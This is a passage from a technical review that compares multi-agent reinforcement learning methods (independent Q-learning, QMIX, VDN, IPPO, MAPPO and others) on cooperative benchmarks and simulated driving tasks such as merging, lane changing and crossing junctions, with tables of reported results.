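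In Sun and colleagues' StarCraft experiments, the summed distance grew almost in proportion to the number of agents when the clip was fixed at 0.1. With clips of 0.5 and 1.0, learning stalled early, especially in large teams, while a clip of 0.01 made the updates too small for teams of five and eight. Clipping also bounds the ratios only loosely, because it removes the incentive to move them past the limit but doesn't prevent it. Some ratios exceeded 1.2 with a clip of 0.1, and some reached 1.6 with a clip of 0.3. Once the clip suited the team size, IPPO and MAPPO performed similarly on all four maps in the comparison.

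### Central and local critics push the same way on average

Theory gives a reason to expect such similar results. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared critics that score actions, $Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})$ for the central one and $Q_i(h_i,a_i)$ for the local one. They proved that both give a policy the same expected gradient under three conditions: the critics have converged to the true values of the current policies, the histories have a fixed length, and all agents' policies have the same form. The proof rests on one relation:

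$$Q_i(h_i,a_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\;\big|\;h_i,a_i\,\big]$$

The local critic's value is the average of the central critic's values over everything the partners might have seen and done. If car 2 goes half the time, a central critic gives car 1's Go a value of −10 or 8, depending on what car 2 did, and a local critic gives it the average, −1.

A central critic therefore does not solve the lane swap. It can learn that both cars starting is worth 8, but each car's update still averages over what the partner currently does. With a partner that chooses at random, Start still does worse on average than the alternatives, so the update makes it less likely. Lyu and colleagues ran the climbing game 50 times with each kind of critic. Both kinds converged on the joint action worth 5, while a single controller that chose for both agents found the one worth 11.

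The two critics do differ in noise. Lyu and colleagues proved that the central critic's gradient varies at least as much as the local one's. In the example above, the central critic's score for Go has a standard deviation of 9, while the local critic's has none because it has already averaged over the partner's actions. Differences in what the partners have observed add more noise. In a task where agents had to catch a moving target together, the central critic's performance fell relative to the local critic's as the grid grew from 4×4 to 12×12. In three navigation tasks where agents only had to avoid colliding for a few steps, the local critic converged reliably, but some runs with the central critic struggled. The two critics performed similarly in a merging task.

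The main argument for a centralised critic is that real critics never fully converge. When a partner changes its policy, the averages a local critic has learned become wrong and it has to relearn them. A centralised critic that distinguishes the joint actions can adapt more directly. Lyu and colleagues conclude that local critics tend to be more biased and centralised critics noisier, and that the better choice depends on the task.

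MAPPO's critic complicates this comparison because it estimates the value of situations, not actions. In both IPPO and MAPPO, the partner's action affects the advantage through the team reward. In the right-of-way game the cars have nothing to observe, so both critics learn the same value and the two methods are identical. If each car goes half the time, that value is 1.5. When one car goes and the other yields, the team reward is 8, so both cars get an advantage of 8 − 1.5 = 6.5.

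A centralised critic differs from a local one only when the global state contains something a car can't observe. If a queue has formed beyond a merging car's 150-metre range, the centralised critic already predicts low rewards, so they don't lower its estimate of the car's latest manoeuvre. With a local critic, they do until the queue comes into view. MAPPO's critic can thus remove noise from hidden traffic but not from partners exploring at the same moment, and the ten-car credit problem includes both.

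### A critic that knows too much

Giving the critic extra information can also bias the policies' gradients. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen when the critic receives only the true state. Such a critic assigns each state one value, averaged over all the histories that lead there. Suppose a parked truck hides a side road, and a car can creep forward to look before crossing. The state is nearly the same whether or not the car has looked, so the critic gives looking almost no credit, even though the car drives much better afterwards.

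In their test case, two agents face two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Listening gives the team a reward of −2 and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time. After both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, opening the right-hand door earns an average reward of 19.93. For the policies they analysed, the state-only critic values one more round of listening at −18.175, the same value it assigns when the agents have heard nothing.

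In MAPPO, $\lambda$ affects the size of this bias, which comes from the critic's value for the next state. The advantage relies on that value when $\lambda$ is close to 0. When $\lambda$ is close to 1, the advantage relies mostly on the rewards that followed, and the critic serves mainly as a baseline.

A critic that receives both the state and the agents' histories is unbiased. In theory, it has the noisiest gradients of any unbiased critic, but it did well in the experiments because it was easier to train accurately. The 2024 paper classifies Yu and colleagues' MAPPO as this type. A driving study's critic would not be this type if it had no memory and received only vehicle positions and speeds.

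### Two cars that can't tell themselves apart

Suppose one shared policy network drives both cars in the right-of-way game, and both receive identical inputs. They must then go with the same probability $p$, and the expected team reward is

$$-10p^2 + 8 \cdot 2p(1-p) = 16p - 26p^2$$

This is highest at $p = 4/13$ (about 0.31), where it equals 2.46. The cars then crash in about 9% of meetings, both wait in 48%, and pass smoothly in 43%. If one car went and the other yielded at each meeting, they would earn 8 every time.

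Small policy steps lead to this compromise. The gradient raises $p$ when it is below 0.31 and lowers it when it is above, so the cars settle near 0.31, with an average payoff of about −3.8, instead of swinging between gridlock and crashes as the Q-learners did. IPPO gains as much as MAPPO here. Even a critic that knew all four payoffs exactly would not improve the result, because the network it trains would still give both cars the same probability.

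As with a shared Q-network, the remedy has to change either the cars' own inputs, by adding an index number or an observation such as which car is closer, or the order in which the cars decide. Giving an index only to the critic would not help. With index numbers, strangers meeting at a real junction would also have to agree on who is car 1.

Repeated decisions also help. Suppose that when both cars wait, they choose again 0.2 seconds later, and that once one car moves, the other can see it and stays back. Two identical cars then do best if each goes with a probability of about 0.06 per decision. Their average reward is about 6.9, they take about 1.7 seconds to settle which goes first, and they crash in about 3% of meetings. The policy's randomness breaks the tie, which a greedy Q-learner can break only by exploring.

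With a separate network for each car, the compromise at 0.31 is unstable. If car 2 goes a little more often, car 1 does better by going less, and car 2 then gains more by going. The cars take on distinct roles, though it may take a while for their policies to differ by chance.

### Using the critic and the updates differently

COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, uses a central critic to work out each agent's own contribution. It compares the joint action with the average over what agent $i$ might have done instead, keeping the other agents' actions fixed:

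$$A_i = Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a'} \pi_i(a'|h_i)\, Q\big(s,(a',\mathbf{a}_{-i})\big)$$

If both cars choose at random and car 1 goes while car 2 yields, MAPPO gives each car an advantage of 6.5. COMA gives car 1 an advantage of 4, since yielding would have earned the team 0 instead of 8. Car 2 gets 9, because going would have caused a crash. A car far down the road whose action made no difference gets 0 from COMA and the full team advantage from MAPPO. COMA's method resembles difference rewards, but its critic estimates what other actions would have earned, so the simulator does not have to replay the traffic.

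COMA changes the noise in the policy updates but not their average. In the lane swap with a random partner, Start has an average advantage of −0.89 under both methods, so COMA's cars also learn not to start. *COIN* applies a counterfactual baseline to driving. It trains a local critic on each vehicle's own reward and a central critic on the global reward, and uses the baseline with the central critic.

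HAPPO, the PPO version of a method called HATRPO, changes the order of the updates. It relies on splitting the joint advantage into a sum, which for two cars is

$$A(a_1,a_2) = A_1(a_1) + A_2(a_2\,|\,a_1)$$

When car 1 goes and car 2 yields, the total of 6.5 splits into −2.5 for car 1's choice and 9 for car 2's choice given car 1's. The cars then update one after another. Before car 2 updates, the trainer multiplies car 2's advantages by the ratio of car 1's new action probabilities to its old ones, so car 2's update accounts for car 1's new policy.

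Suppose the cars have separate policies, each goes 5% of the time, and every update continues until the clipped objective is flat at $\epsilon = 0.2$. If they update simultaneously, as in MAPPO, both rise to 24% and then to 39%. Yielding is better when the other car goes more than 31% of the time, so both fall back, and they keep moving together between about 17% and 45% until chance separates them. If they update in turn, car 1 rises to 39% in the second round before car 2 updates. Car 2 then drops to 9%, which settles that car 1 goes and car 2 yields.

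Sequential updates need a separate network for each car, because updating a shared network for car 1 would change car 2's policy as well. They don't solve the lane swap either. Car 1 updates first, while car 2 still chooses at random, and learns to start less often. Car 2 then has even less reason to start.

Saleh Abadi, Eck and Soh (2026), in *TANDEM*, start from the fact that the critic disappears once training ends. Their method reads one central critic twice at every step, once with the full state and once with everything hidden that the agent can't observe. This gives a central advantage $\hat A^G$ and a local advantage $\hat A^W$. When the two have the same sign, the policy trains on the local one. When they disagree, a gate between 0 and 1 mixes in the central one:

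$$\hat A = \chi\,\hat A^G + (1-\chi)\,\hat A^W, \qquad \chi = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\max(0,\,-\hat A^G \hat A^W)}{\text{MAD}}\right)$$

MAD measures the typical spread of the products $\hat A^G \hat A^W$ in the batch. Suppose a manoeuvre looks bad from the car's own view (−1) but good with the full state (+2), and MAD is 4. The gate is then 0.46 and the mixed advantage is about +0.39.

TANDEM outscored six other methods, including MAPPO, COMA and QMIX, in eight of nine set-ups, which involved finding targets, sampling a field and fighting wildfires. Each result comes from a single training seed, so chance could account for some of the margins. The gate seems to explain little of them. On two control tasks where it never opened, TANDEM still beat MAPPO, by 41.16 to 39.19 and by 48.00 to 42.40. On the larger target-finding map, training on the central advantage alone scored 9.10, against 6.91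 for the full method. Forcing the gate shut made a significant difference in only one set-up, a wildfire task in which firefighters and fires come and go, where the return fell from 290.1 to 272.6. Saleh Abadi and colleagues leave a baseline with the same critic architecture as a next step, so TANDEM's advantage over MAPPO may come largely from its attention-based critic.

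## How do the three families compare on standard cooperative tests?

Han and colleagues' curves don't show whether the independent Q-learners fluctuated because each car learned separately or because they used Q-learning. Experiments outside driving can help separate these causes because they compare IQL, VDN, QMIX, IPPO and MAPPO on the same tasks with several seeds, which road studies rarely do. IPPO learns independently but without Q-values, while VDN and QMIX apply Q-learning to a team value, so seeing which methods fail together gives a clue to the cause.

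### The 2020 benchmark

Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, trained nine algorithms on 25 tasks with two to ten agents and a team reward, using five seeds per task. They tuned every algorithm on one task per environment and released the code as EPyMARL, which many later studies use.

In level-based foraging, agents on a grid collect food, and a group can pick up an item only if its members' levels add up to at least the item's level. In the warehouse environment, robots fetch shelves through narrow aisles. Each robot sees only the 3×3 cells around it and earns nothing until it completes a delivery. The table shows the best average return during training for a selection of tasks. Higher is better, and the scale differs from row to row.

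| Task | IQL | VDN | QMIX | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding a partner by signals, 2 agents | −18.4 | −16.0 | −11.6 | −13.1 | −10.7 |
| StarCraft, 3 soldiers against 5 | 21.2 | 19.0 | 16.0 | 19.4 | 18.2 |
| StarCraft, 10 soldiers of mixed types | 13.7 | 18.5 | 18.4 | 11.4 | 17.8 |
| Foraging, 8×8 grid, 2 agents | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Foraging, 15×15 grid, 3 agents | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
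| Warehouse, 4 robots | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 31.8 | 49.4 |

IQL had the highest return of all nine algorithms in the battle of three against five, but it learned almost nothing in the warehouse. Papoudakis and colleagues attribute its failures to stale records in the replay buffer, which the table supports only in part. In the ten-soldier battle, the methods with central training scored about 18 and the independent ones 11 to 14. IPPO has no replay buffer and still did worse than IQL there, so stale records can't be the whole explanation. In the warehouse and on the large foraging grid, the PPO methods did better than the Q-learning methods, with or without central training. VDN and QMIX failed there along with IQL, even though they record every partner's action.

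Papoudakis and colleagues also gave the PPO methods ten times as many time steps (40 million against 4 million in the warehouse) because these methods can't reuse old data. The warehouse result could therefore reflect the amount of data as well as the type of algorithm.

### StarCraft and the effect of tuning

For several years, researchers compared cooperative methods mainly on StarCraft battles, where the ranking depended heavily on settings. MAPPO led on two of the five maps in the 2020 benchmark and QMIX on none. According to *MARLlib* (2022), however, PyMARL2, which extends the same code as EPyMARL, contains a fine-tuned QMIX with state-of-the-art StarCraft results. IPPO scored 13.4 to MAPPO's 20.4 on the map that Papoudakis and colleagues used for tuning, but it matched MAPPO in Sun and colleagues' runs with a well-chosen clipping value.

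Newer tests have moved away from those maps. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis et al., 2025) compared 11 algorithms, with five seeds, on harder tasks without enemy teams. Several methods with top results on StarCraft or simulated football did worse than the standard ones. The study didn't include IQL or IPPO, but it gave every algorithm the same number of time steps, so unequal data can't explain the gaps between them. QMIX still scored 0 and MAPPO 17.1 after 40 million steps each on a harder warehouse task with four robots. QPLEX, which also factorises a team value, reached 11.7 with large differences between seeds, so Q-learning doesn't always fail there.

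QMIX also fell further behind MAPPO as teams grew. On a task where agents must stand on pressure plates to unlock rooms, QMIX scored −211 with four agents and −3,462 with six, while MAPPO scored −136 and −494. QMIX did better in a cooperative version of the video game Pong, where the agents observe images, scoring 199.6 to MAPPO's 13.2.

The comparison in *TABX* (2026), a fast battle simulator, again includes IQL and IPPO. QMIX beat IQL in several scenarios. IPPO and MAPPO did well in most scenarios, and IPPO came out ahead in three. The paper suggests that a centralised critic can generalise poorly or give misleading value estimates, as De Witt and colleagues reported in 2020.

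### Adding one difficulty at a time

In most benchmarks a task is hard for several reasons at once, so a poor score doesn't identify the cause. Wang and colleagues tried to avoid this in their 2026 study of vehicles that share radio channels. Each agent is a radio link between two vehicles and picks a channel and a transmission power. Two links on the same channel interfere with each other, and all links receive one team reward. The tasks start simple and become harder in steps:

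1. Four links make a single decision, with the vehicles in fixed positions.
2. The episode lengthens to 50 decisions.
3. Signal strength fluctuates at random.
4. The number of links rises to 8 and then 16.
5. One set of policies must cope with up to 60,000 different arrangements of vehicles.
6. Each link sees only its own channel conditions and message queue.

Wang and colleagues ran eight algorithms with five seeds on every task. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and a strong reference solution gets about 1.

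| Task | Links | IQL | VDN | QMIX | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed positions, fluctuating signals | 16 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Many arrangements, full view | 4 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Many arrangements, full view | 16 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Many arrangements, local view | 4 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Many arrangements, local view | 16 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

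In the one-decision task, all eight algorithms scored at least 0.98. IQL and its hysteretic version found the best joint action in 68% of runs, compared with 91% for VDN and QMIX, but in their other runs they settled on joint actions that were nearly as good. Non-stationarity and coordination problems together lowered scores by about one percentage point. This is limited evidence because the design doesn't separate the two effects and the task has only four agents and one decision. A lane swap with a heavy penalty could give a very different result.

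IQL fell behind when one set of policies had to handle many arrangements, ranking sixth or lower out of eight in all six such tasks. Wang and colleagues then tested whether the cause was the number of arrangements or their novelty. With 16 links, IQL scored 0.80 when they trained separate policies for each of nine arrangements, but 0.35 on the same nine when it had to learn one set of policies for all 60,000. IPPO dropped only from 0.94 to 0.85. Testing IQL on arrangements it had never seen made no further difference.

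Value factorisation recovered little of this loss. In the tasks with many arrangements, VDN and QMIX scored on average 1 to 7 points higher than IQL and its hysteretic version. In the tasks with fixed positions and fluctuating signals, they scored 3 to 4 points lower with four or eight links and 3.5 points higher with 16. The hysteretic version scored about the same as plain IQL in all of these tasks, so mistaken pessimism about partners was probably not the main problem.

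The much larger gap between the PPO methods and Q-learning is harder to interpret. In the tasks with many arrangements, IPPO and MAPPO trained for 10 million time steps with one network shared by all links, while the Q-learners trained for 1.5 million with a separate network for each link. With 16 links, IPPO's network learned from about 100 times as many decisions as each IQL network did. Wang and colleagues chose the training lengths so that the learning curves would level off, and the computing time was similar, but we can't tell from these runs how IQL would have done with parameter sharing.

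### Similar returns, different teamwork

Cardei and colleagues gave every method the same number of time steps within each set-up. In their main environment, three to nine agents spread out over a map to complete 6 to 100 tasks. If several agents pick the same task at once, the nearest one gets it and the others lose a turn. All agents start from the same place, so their first choice resembles a larger version of the right-of-way game.

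The study covers nine set-ups with five seeds each. IQL had the lowest return in five set-ups, 2 to 6% behind the best method, and the gap was largest with nine agents. IQL kept up with the other methods on the largest map with five agents, where it ranked fifth, fourth and second out of eight as the number of tasks rose from 25 to 100. Agents on that map spend most of their time travelling, so losing a turn matters little.

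IQL's agents nevertheless lost more turns than any other method's in all nine set-ups. With nine agents, an average of 0.62 agents lost their turn under IQL each time the team chose tasks, compared with 0.37 under QMIX and 0.24 under MAPPO. On the largest map with 25 tasks, IQL's return was within 1% of MAPPO's, but its agents lost three times as many turns. In traffic, two cars that choose the same gap could collide.

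Directly penalizing agents for picking the same task barely helped. With five agents and 12 tasks, the penalty cut conflicts by 12% under QMIX and 4% under IQL, and IQL's conflict rate stayed nearly twice QMIX's. The penalty depended on how many agents lost conflicts across the whole team, so each IQL agent again had to work out its own share. That may explain the weak effect, although Cardei and colleagues did not test it.

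The ranking was different in level-based foraging, where Cardei and colleagues ran IQL, QMIX, IPPO and MAPPO on four tasks. IQL came first in both two-agent tasks, scoring 0.99 out of 1, and third in both three-agent tasks, behind MAPPO and IPPO. It beat QMIX in all four. In the two-agent tasks, IQL's agents also failed less often when trying to pick up food. When the agents could see the whole grid, 19% of their attempts failed, compared with 53% under MAPPO.

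In the study's warehouse tests with four robots, IPPO scored 18.5 and MAPPO 4.7, the reverse of the 2020 order. Different settings may explain the reversal. Cardei and colleagues used EPyMARL's default settings for both methods, whereas Papoudakis and colleagues had tuned theirs on that layout.

### When learning joint actions doesn't pay

Atif, Atif and colleagues compared only two methods, IQL and central Q-learning. Two predators hunted two prey under six combinations of speed and stamina, with ten seeds each. Both teams were learning, so each method was tested as predator and as prey, against both methods. IQL ranked first in both roles. Central Q-learning was significantly worse in 22 of 24 comparisons on the small grid and in all 24 on the larger one.

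Part of that slowdown came from sharing the reward. Each IQL agent learned from its own reward, while each central team learned from the sum of its agents' rewards. When IQL agents also learned from the sum, hunts between equally fast teams on the small grid took 3.3 steps longer. Replacing the agents' separate tables with a joint one added another 4.3 steps.

Neither method produced much teamwork. On the small grid, trained predators caught prey together more often than random ones in 20 of 24 cases, but they usually approached from the same side instead of surrounding it. Pairs caught more than their two members would have caught with random partners in only two cases, both involving independent learners.

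How the code broke ties between equally valued actions also changed the result on the larger grid. The usual IQL code takes the first action in the list, while the central learner chose at random. When both teams used the same method, IQL's hunts were shorter in five of the six settings. Once both methods broke ties at random, the central learner's hunts were shorter in five. Tie-breaking mattered because the agents had never tried most of the actions they rated best. Exact ties are rare in neural networks, but too little experience of a large set of joint actions is a problem there too.

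### What predicts the gap

**Penalties for acting alone** cause nearly every method to fail, so they don't separate IQL from the rest. Papoudakis and colleagues tested nine algorithms on 25 rounds of Claus and Boutilier's penalty game. With no penalty, all nine earned the maximum of 250. With a penalty of 25 or more, all nine earned 50 because the agents chose the safe action, worth 2, in every round, so QMIX's mixing network and MAPPO's critic didn't help. Tasks that need a partner don't always cause this failure. In the two-agent foraging tasks that IQL won, both agents must pick up the food together, but an agent that tries alone loses only time.

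**Sparse rewards** hurt Q-learning methods in general and remove most of QMIX's advantage over IQL. In the 2020 benchmark, QMIX scored higher than IQL on eight of the nine navigation and StarCraft tasks, where rewards are frequent. On the ten foraging and warehouse tasks, it scored higher on two, tied on one and scored lower on seven, though many of the differences were small. Papoudakis and colleagues conclude that a trainer needs frequent rewards before it can divide a team value among the agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues dispute this because QMIX scored 0.94 on a three-agent foraging task with sparse rewards. However, QMIX scored 0 when the grid was one cell wider.

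Adding agents widens the gap between Q-learning and PPO much more than the gap between IQL and QMIX. In Wang and colleagues' tasks with many arrangements and a full view, the four actor-critic methods led the four value-based ones by 8 points with four links and by 36 with 16. VDN and QMIX led the independent Q-learners by 2.5 points with four links, 7 with eight and 2.5 with 16. In foraging, IQL's score fell from 0.99 with two agents to 0.30 with three, but this is less clear evidence because the grid also grew.

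Centralised critics can help when agents have only partial views. In Wang and colleagues' study, they added 2.5 to 4 points when agents saw only local information, but nothing when every agent saw everything. The 2020 warehouse results fit this. MAPPO's lead over IPPO was small with two robots and large with four, which can block one another in the aisles.

Q-learners, however, sometimes did better when they observed less. When Wang and colleagues blanked out everything except each link's own conditions in a 16-link test, leaving the network unchanged, IQL's score rose from 0.35 to 0.55 and VDN's from 0.35 to 0.60. In three-agent foraging, IQL scored 0.63 with a limited view and 0.30 with a full one. A car using Q-learning may therefore learn worse if it receives data on every vehicle in the area than if it observes only its neighbours.

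By these measures, Chen and colleagues' on-ramp merge is a mixed case for IQL. It has at most six cars, and each sees only its neighbours and earns a reward at every decision, which should suit IQL. But the traffic differs from one episode to the next, and a car that misjudges its partner may crash.

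## What have tests on merging, lane changing and crossings found?

Few road studies compare the three families directly. A typical study introduces a new method and tests it in simulation against two or three older ones, using at most three random seeds. These studies still help explain why coordination fails, because some include independent learners and others vary the reward, the cars' input or a safety rule.

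### Independent learners in traffic

On a simulated two-lane highway, independent Q-learning had a higher average score than MAPPO, but its scores varied more. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Lane Changing of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2021) had up to six automated cars overtake slower traffic on a road shared with up to six human-driven cars. The reward resembles the one in Chen and colleagues' merging test, plus a penalty for abrupt speed changes and lane changes. The table gives the mean reward per episode and its standard deviation. MADQN is the independent Q-learner, and MA2C is Zhou and colleagues' own method, an actor-critic without PPO's clipping.

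| Automated cars | MADQN | MA2C | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 47.5 ± 27.9 | 58.0 ± 9.3 | 32.0 ± 6.6 |
| 2–4 | 51.6 ± 32.9 | 44.7 ± 10.9 | 19.3 ± 16.1 |
| 4–6 | 48.5 ± 24.1 | 32.6 ± 8.2 | 5.1 ± 19.8 |

MADQN's score hardly changed as traffic grew denser, while MAPPO's fell almost to zero. But MADQN's deviation was about three times MA2C's at every density. This pattern could come from a learner that usually drives fast and occasionally crashes, or from one good training run and one bad one. Zhou and colleagues report no collision rates for this comparison, so either explanation is possible.

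Zhou and colleagues used two seeds, which is too few to rank the methods. If the reported deviations are between seeds, even the largest gap between MADQN and MAPPO, 43 points in the densest traffic, is only about twice its standard error. Their MAPPO may also not be the standard method, because they describe it as PPO extended to several agents and mention no central critic. They list parameter sharing and a neighbourhood reward as features of their own method, so they may have trained the other methods without them.

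Independent learning also did well in a merging study. In *To Cooperate or Not*, Wang, Xu and Wu (2024) compared independent DQN with two methods built for cooperation. In bi-level actor-critic, one agent chooses its action first and the other responds. MADDPG gives each agent a critic that sees every agent's observations and actions. They measured training efficiency, merge rate, speed, acceleration and collisions, and independent DQN did better in many cases. They conclude that the best choice depends on the traffic and the objective. One possible reason for independent DQN's results is that merging cars can react to one another instead of having to choose at the same moment.

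*Resolve Highway Conflict in Multi-Autonomous Vehicle Controls with Local State Attention* (Ta, Le and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of a central critic by comparing MAPPO with IPPO, which uses local critics. Two to six automated cars, which all share one reward, merge among human-driven cars while a priority vehicle tries to pass at twice the human drivers' speed. Across three seeds, MAPPO and IPPO performed about equally, and both did better than a multi-agent actor-critic without clipping. This fits the theoretical result that central and local critics give the same policy updates on average.

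In the two densest settings, with eight and twelve ordinary vehicles, neither method learned to drive usefully. Ta and colleagues then added an attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each feature of the nearest vehicles, and MAPPO kept improving in both settings. The layer uses only a car's own observation, so part of the difficulty was interpreting a crowded scene.

The results also depended on what the cars observed. The learner did better when it observed fewer vehicles in light traffic and more vehicles in dense traffic. Removing the neighbours' velocities badly hurt learning in dense traffic, while removing their positions made no difference. Adding each vehicle's heading made the results worse.

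### Whose reward should a car receive?

Local rewards did better in both highway studies that compared reward designs. Zhou and colleagues repeated Chen and colleagues' comparison for lane changing. At all three traffic densities, the neighbourhood reward again led to higher and less variable scores than a reward averaged over all cars. The gap widened as vehicles were added, as expected from the credit-assignment explanation.

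In Chen and colleagues' comparison with rival methods, the reward's effect is harder to separate from the effects of other changes. The table shows results for four to six automated cars.

| Method | Reward | Safety supervisor | Collision rate | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their learner | neighbourhood | yes | 0 | 22.73 |
| Their learner | neighbourhood | no | 0.16 | 21.71 |
| MAACKTR | global | no | 0.18 | 18.19 |
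| MAPPO | global | no | 0.34 | 22.41 |
| MAA2C | global | no | 0.52 | 19.68 |
| Model predictive control | none | no | 0.40 | 21.02 |

MAA2C and MAACKTR are other actor-critic learners with shared networks. Model predictive control is a conventional planner that repeatedly optimises a car's path using a model of the traffic. In light traffic, MAPPO had no collisions and drove as fast as Chen and colleagues' method. The differences became large only in dense traffic, where three things set their method apart:

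- It used the neighbourhood reward.
- A rule-based supervisor replaced unsafe actions.
- Training started from a policy learned in lighter traffic, which raised the average speed in dense traffic from 18 to 22 metres per second.

The comparison that comes closest to isolating the reward's effect is between the unsupervised learner and MAA2C, since both are actor-critics with a shared network. Their collision rates were 0.16 and 0.52, respectively, but the unsupervised learner's head start in lighter traffic may explain part of the gap.

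This result affects the choice of learning method because VDN and QMIX train on a single team reward, whereas independent Q-learning and PPO can use neighbourhood rewards directly. However, Ta and colleagues' attention-based learner coped with dense traffic using a single team reward, so team rewards don't always fail.

### Value factorisation on the road

Mu and colleagues changed one design choice at a time. In their tests, twenty-four vehicles drive along a three-lane road, and three to twelve of them are automated. Once a second, each automated car can change lanes to join a platoon, a line of connected cars that can follow one another closely. The automated cars share a reward for speed, safety and time spent in platoons, minus a penalty for lane changes.

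Mu and colleagues compared three learners. CNN-QMIX combines QMIX's mixing network with a grid-shaped observation. The VDN version keeps the grid but adds the cars' values together instead of using the mixing network. Standard QMIX keeps the mixing network but replaces the grid with a list of the six nearest vehicles. CNN-QMIX had more than 70% of its cars in platoons after about 100 training episodes. VDN took about 400 episodes to reach 65%, and standard QMIX took about 900. All three ended near 74%.

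The table shows the share of automated cars that were in platoons in later tests, with results for two hand-written rules for comparison. MOBIL is the standard lane-changing formula for simulated human drivers. Greedy changes lanes only when MOBIL approves and the move brings the car closer to another connected vehicle.

| Automated share of traffic | MOBIL | Greedy | Standard QMIX | VDN | CNN-QMIX |
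|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 37.5% | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

Changing the input slowed learning more than replacing the mixing network with a sum, but neither change made much difference to the final result. A plain sum may have been enough because the reward is mostly an average of separate contributions from each car. However, Mu and colleagues used one fixed random seed, so the differences in learning speed may be partly due to chance.

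The published comparisons vary the mixer, the input and the reward weights, but not the layer normalisation that stopped the late collapse. So they don't show how often the collapse happened or how much it reduced the platoon rate.

At crossings, QMIX's results depended heavily on how it was implemented. Guo and colleagues trained eight cars in SUMO with the original QMIX, a modified version and single-agent PPO, using three seeds each. The modified version learned from rewards several steps ahead, clipped each step's reward to a fixed range, used a different optimiser and started from better initial weights. Its reward rose quickly, collapsed while the cars were still exploring, then recovered and settled. The original QMIX never converged, and its results varied greatly between seeds. PPO started well but later declined.

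Guo and colleagues then tested the best saved model from each method:

| | Modified QMIX | Original QMIX | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed (m/s) | 13.52 | 11.32 | 10.48 |
| Fuel use (ml/s) | 2.06 | 2.20 | 2.27 |
| Collisions per episode | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The two versions of QMIX differ by 2.2 metres per second, more than the 0.84 between the original QMIX and PPO. The gap between one QMIX implementation and one PPO implementation may therefore reflect differences in code more than differences in method. Saving the best model also hides instability, since the original QMIX had no collisions here although its training never settled. This PPO was a single-agent method, so its decline is not evidence about MAPPO. When Guo and colleagues doubled the traffic and retrained the modified QMIX, it averaged 12.61 metres per second and had four collisions.

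*Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Lifshits, Bilik and Katz, 2026) has the largest reported margin by which another method outperformed a QMIX variant. In its tests, three learning cars and two cars at constant speed approach a crossing in highway-env. The new method, MAPS, has a central planner that sees every vehicle and broadcasts four numbers to the learning cars. Each learning car combines them with its own position and velocity, then speeds up or slows down.

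| | MAPS | QMIX with demonstrations | VN-MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful episodes | 100% | 69% | 65% |
| Collisions in 900 training episodes | 21 | 147 | 132 |
| Steps to cross | 7.8 | 13.2 | 12.7 |

VN-MADDPG is a version of MADDPG with varying exploration noise. The margin is hard to interpret because all methods ran with one fixed seed and the 100 test episodes used the same 72 layouts as training. QMIX may also have needed more data, since each method trained for at most 45,000 decisions (900 episodes of up to 50 each), whereas Guo and colleagues trained QMIX for 1.5 million time steps.

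MAPS also trained in two phases, first with one learning car and then with three. When Lifshits and colleagues trained it in a single phase, it succeeded in 80% of episodes, much closer to the QMIX variant's 69%. Its cars kept receiving central information while driving. Replacing the planner's four numbers with random ones cut the mean reward from 56.6 to 25.7, and replacing them with zeros cut it to −304.7. The comparison therefore reflects the effect of live central guidance as well as the learning method.

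Lifshits and colleagues set the planner's reward to the lowest reward among the cars still driving, so the planner could not gain by sacrificing one vehicle for the others. Using the average instead lowered the success rate to 80%.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Cooperative Autonomous Driving in Smart Intersections* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also keeps the central controller in place after training. A roadside unit with lidar runs the learned policies and sends throttle, brake and steering commands to one to three cars in CARLA. The policies learn first from recorded human driving and then through MAPPO. Failure rates with three cars stayed below 0.03%. The paper compares the method with MAPPO trained from scratch and with Autoware, a conventional driving system that controlled a single car, but not with independent Q-learning or QMIX.

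### When a rule decides who goes first

Many of these systems include hand-written rules that prevent cars from choosing conflicting actions. *SIGN-MAPPO* (Fan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses such a rule in almost exactly the right-of-way game. The automated car at the front of each lane approaching a crossing chooses Stop or Go. The cars exchange their choices by radio, and each then applies the rule, which can change its own Go to Stop. In SUMO simulations, 97.53% of vehicles completed the crossing and the collision rate was 0.10%.

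Adding a perfect arbiter to the right-of-way game turns a crash worth −10 into a smooth passage worth 8, because the arbiter lets one car through and holds the other when both ask to go. Go now earns 8 whatever the partner does, so the partner's learning no longer changes its value. Yield earns 8 only if the partner goes, so both cars learn to ask for Go. The cycle between gridlock and crashes disappears, and independent Q-learning, VDN, QMIX and MAPPO all solve the game.

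An arbitration rule can also affect what cars learn. Fan and colleagues reward a car when the rule leaves its Go action unchanged and penalise it when the rule changes Go to Stop. A car that the rule regularly overrides therefore has a reason to choose Stop itself, and the learned convention may then be a copy of the rule.

Chen and colleagues' supervisor also settles who goes first. It works through the automated cars in order of priority:

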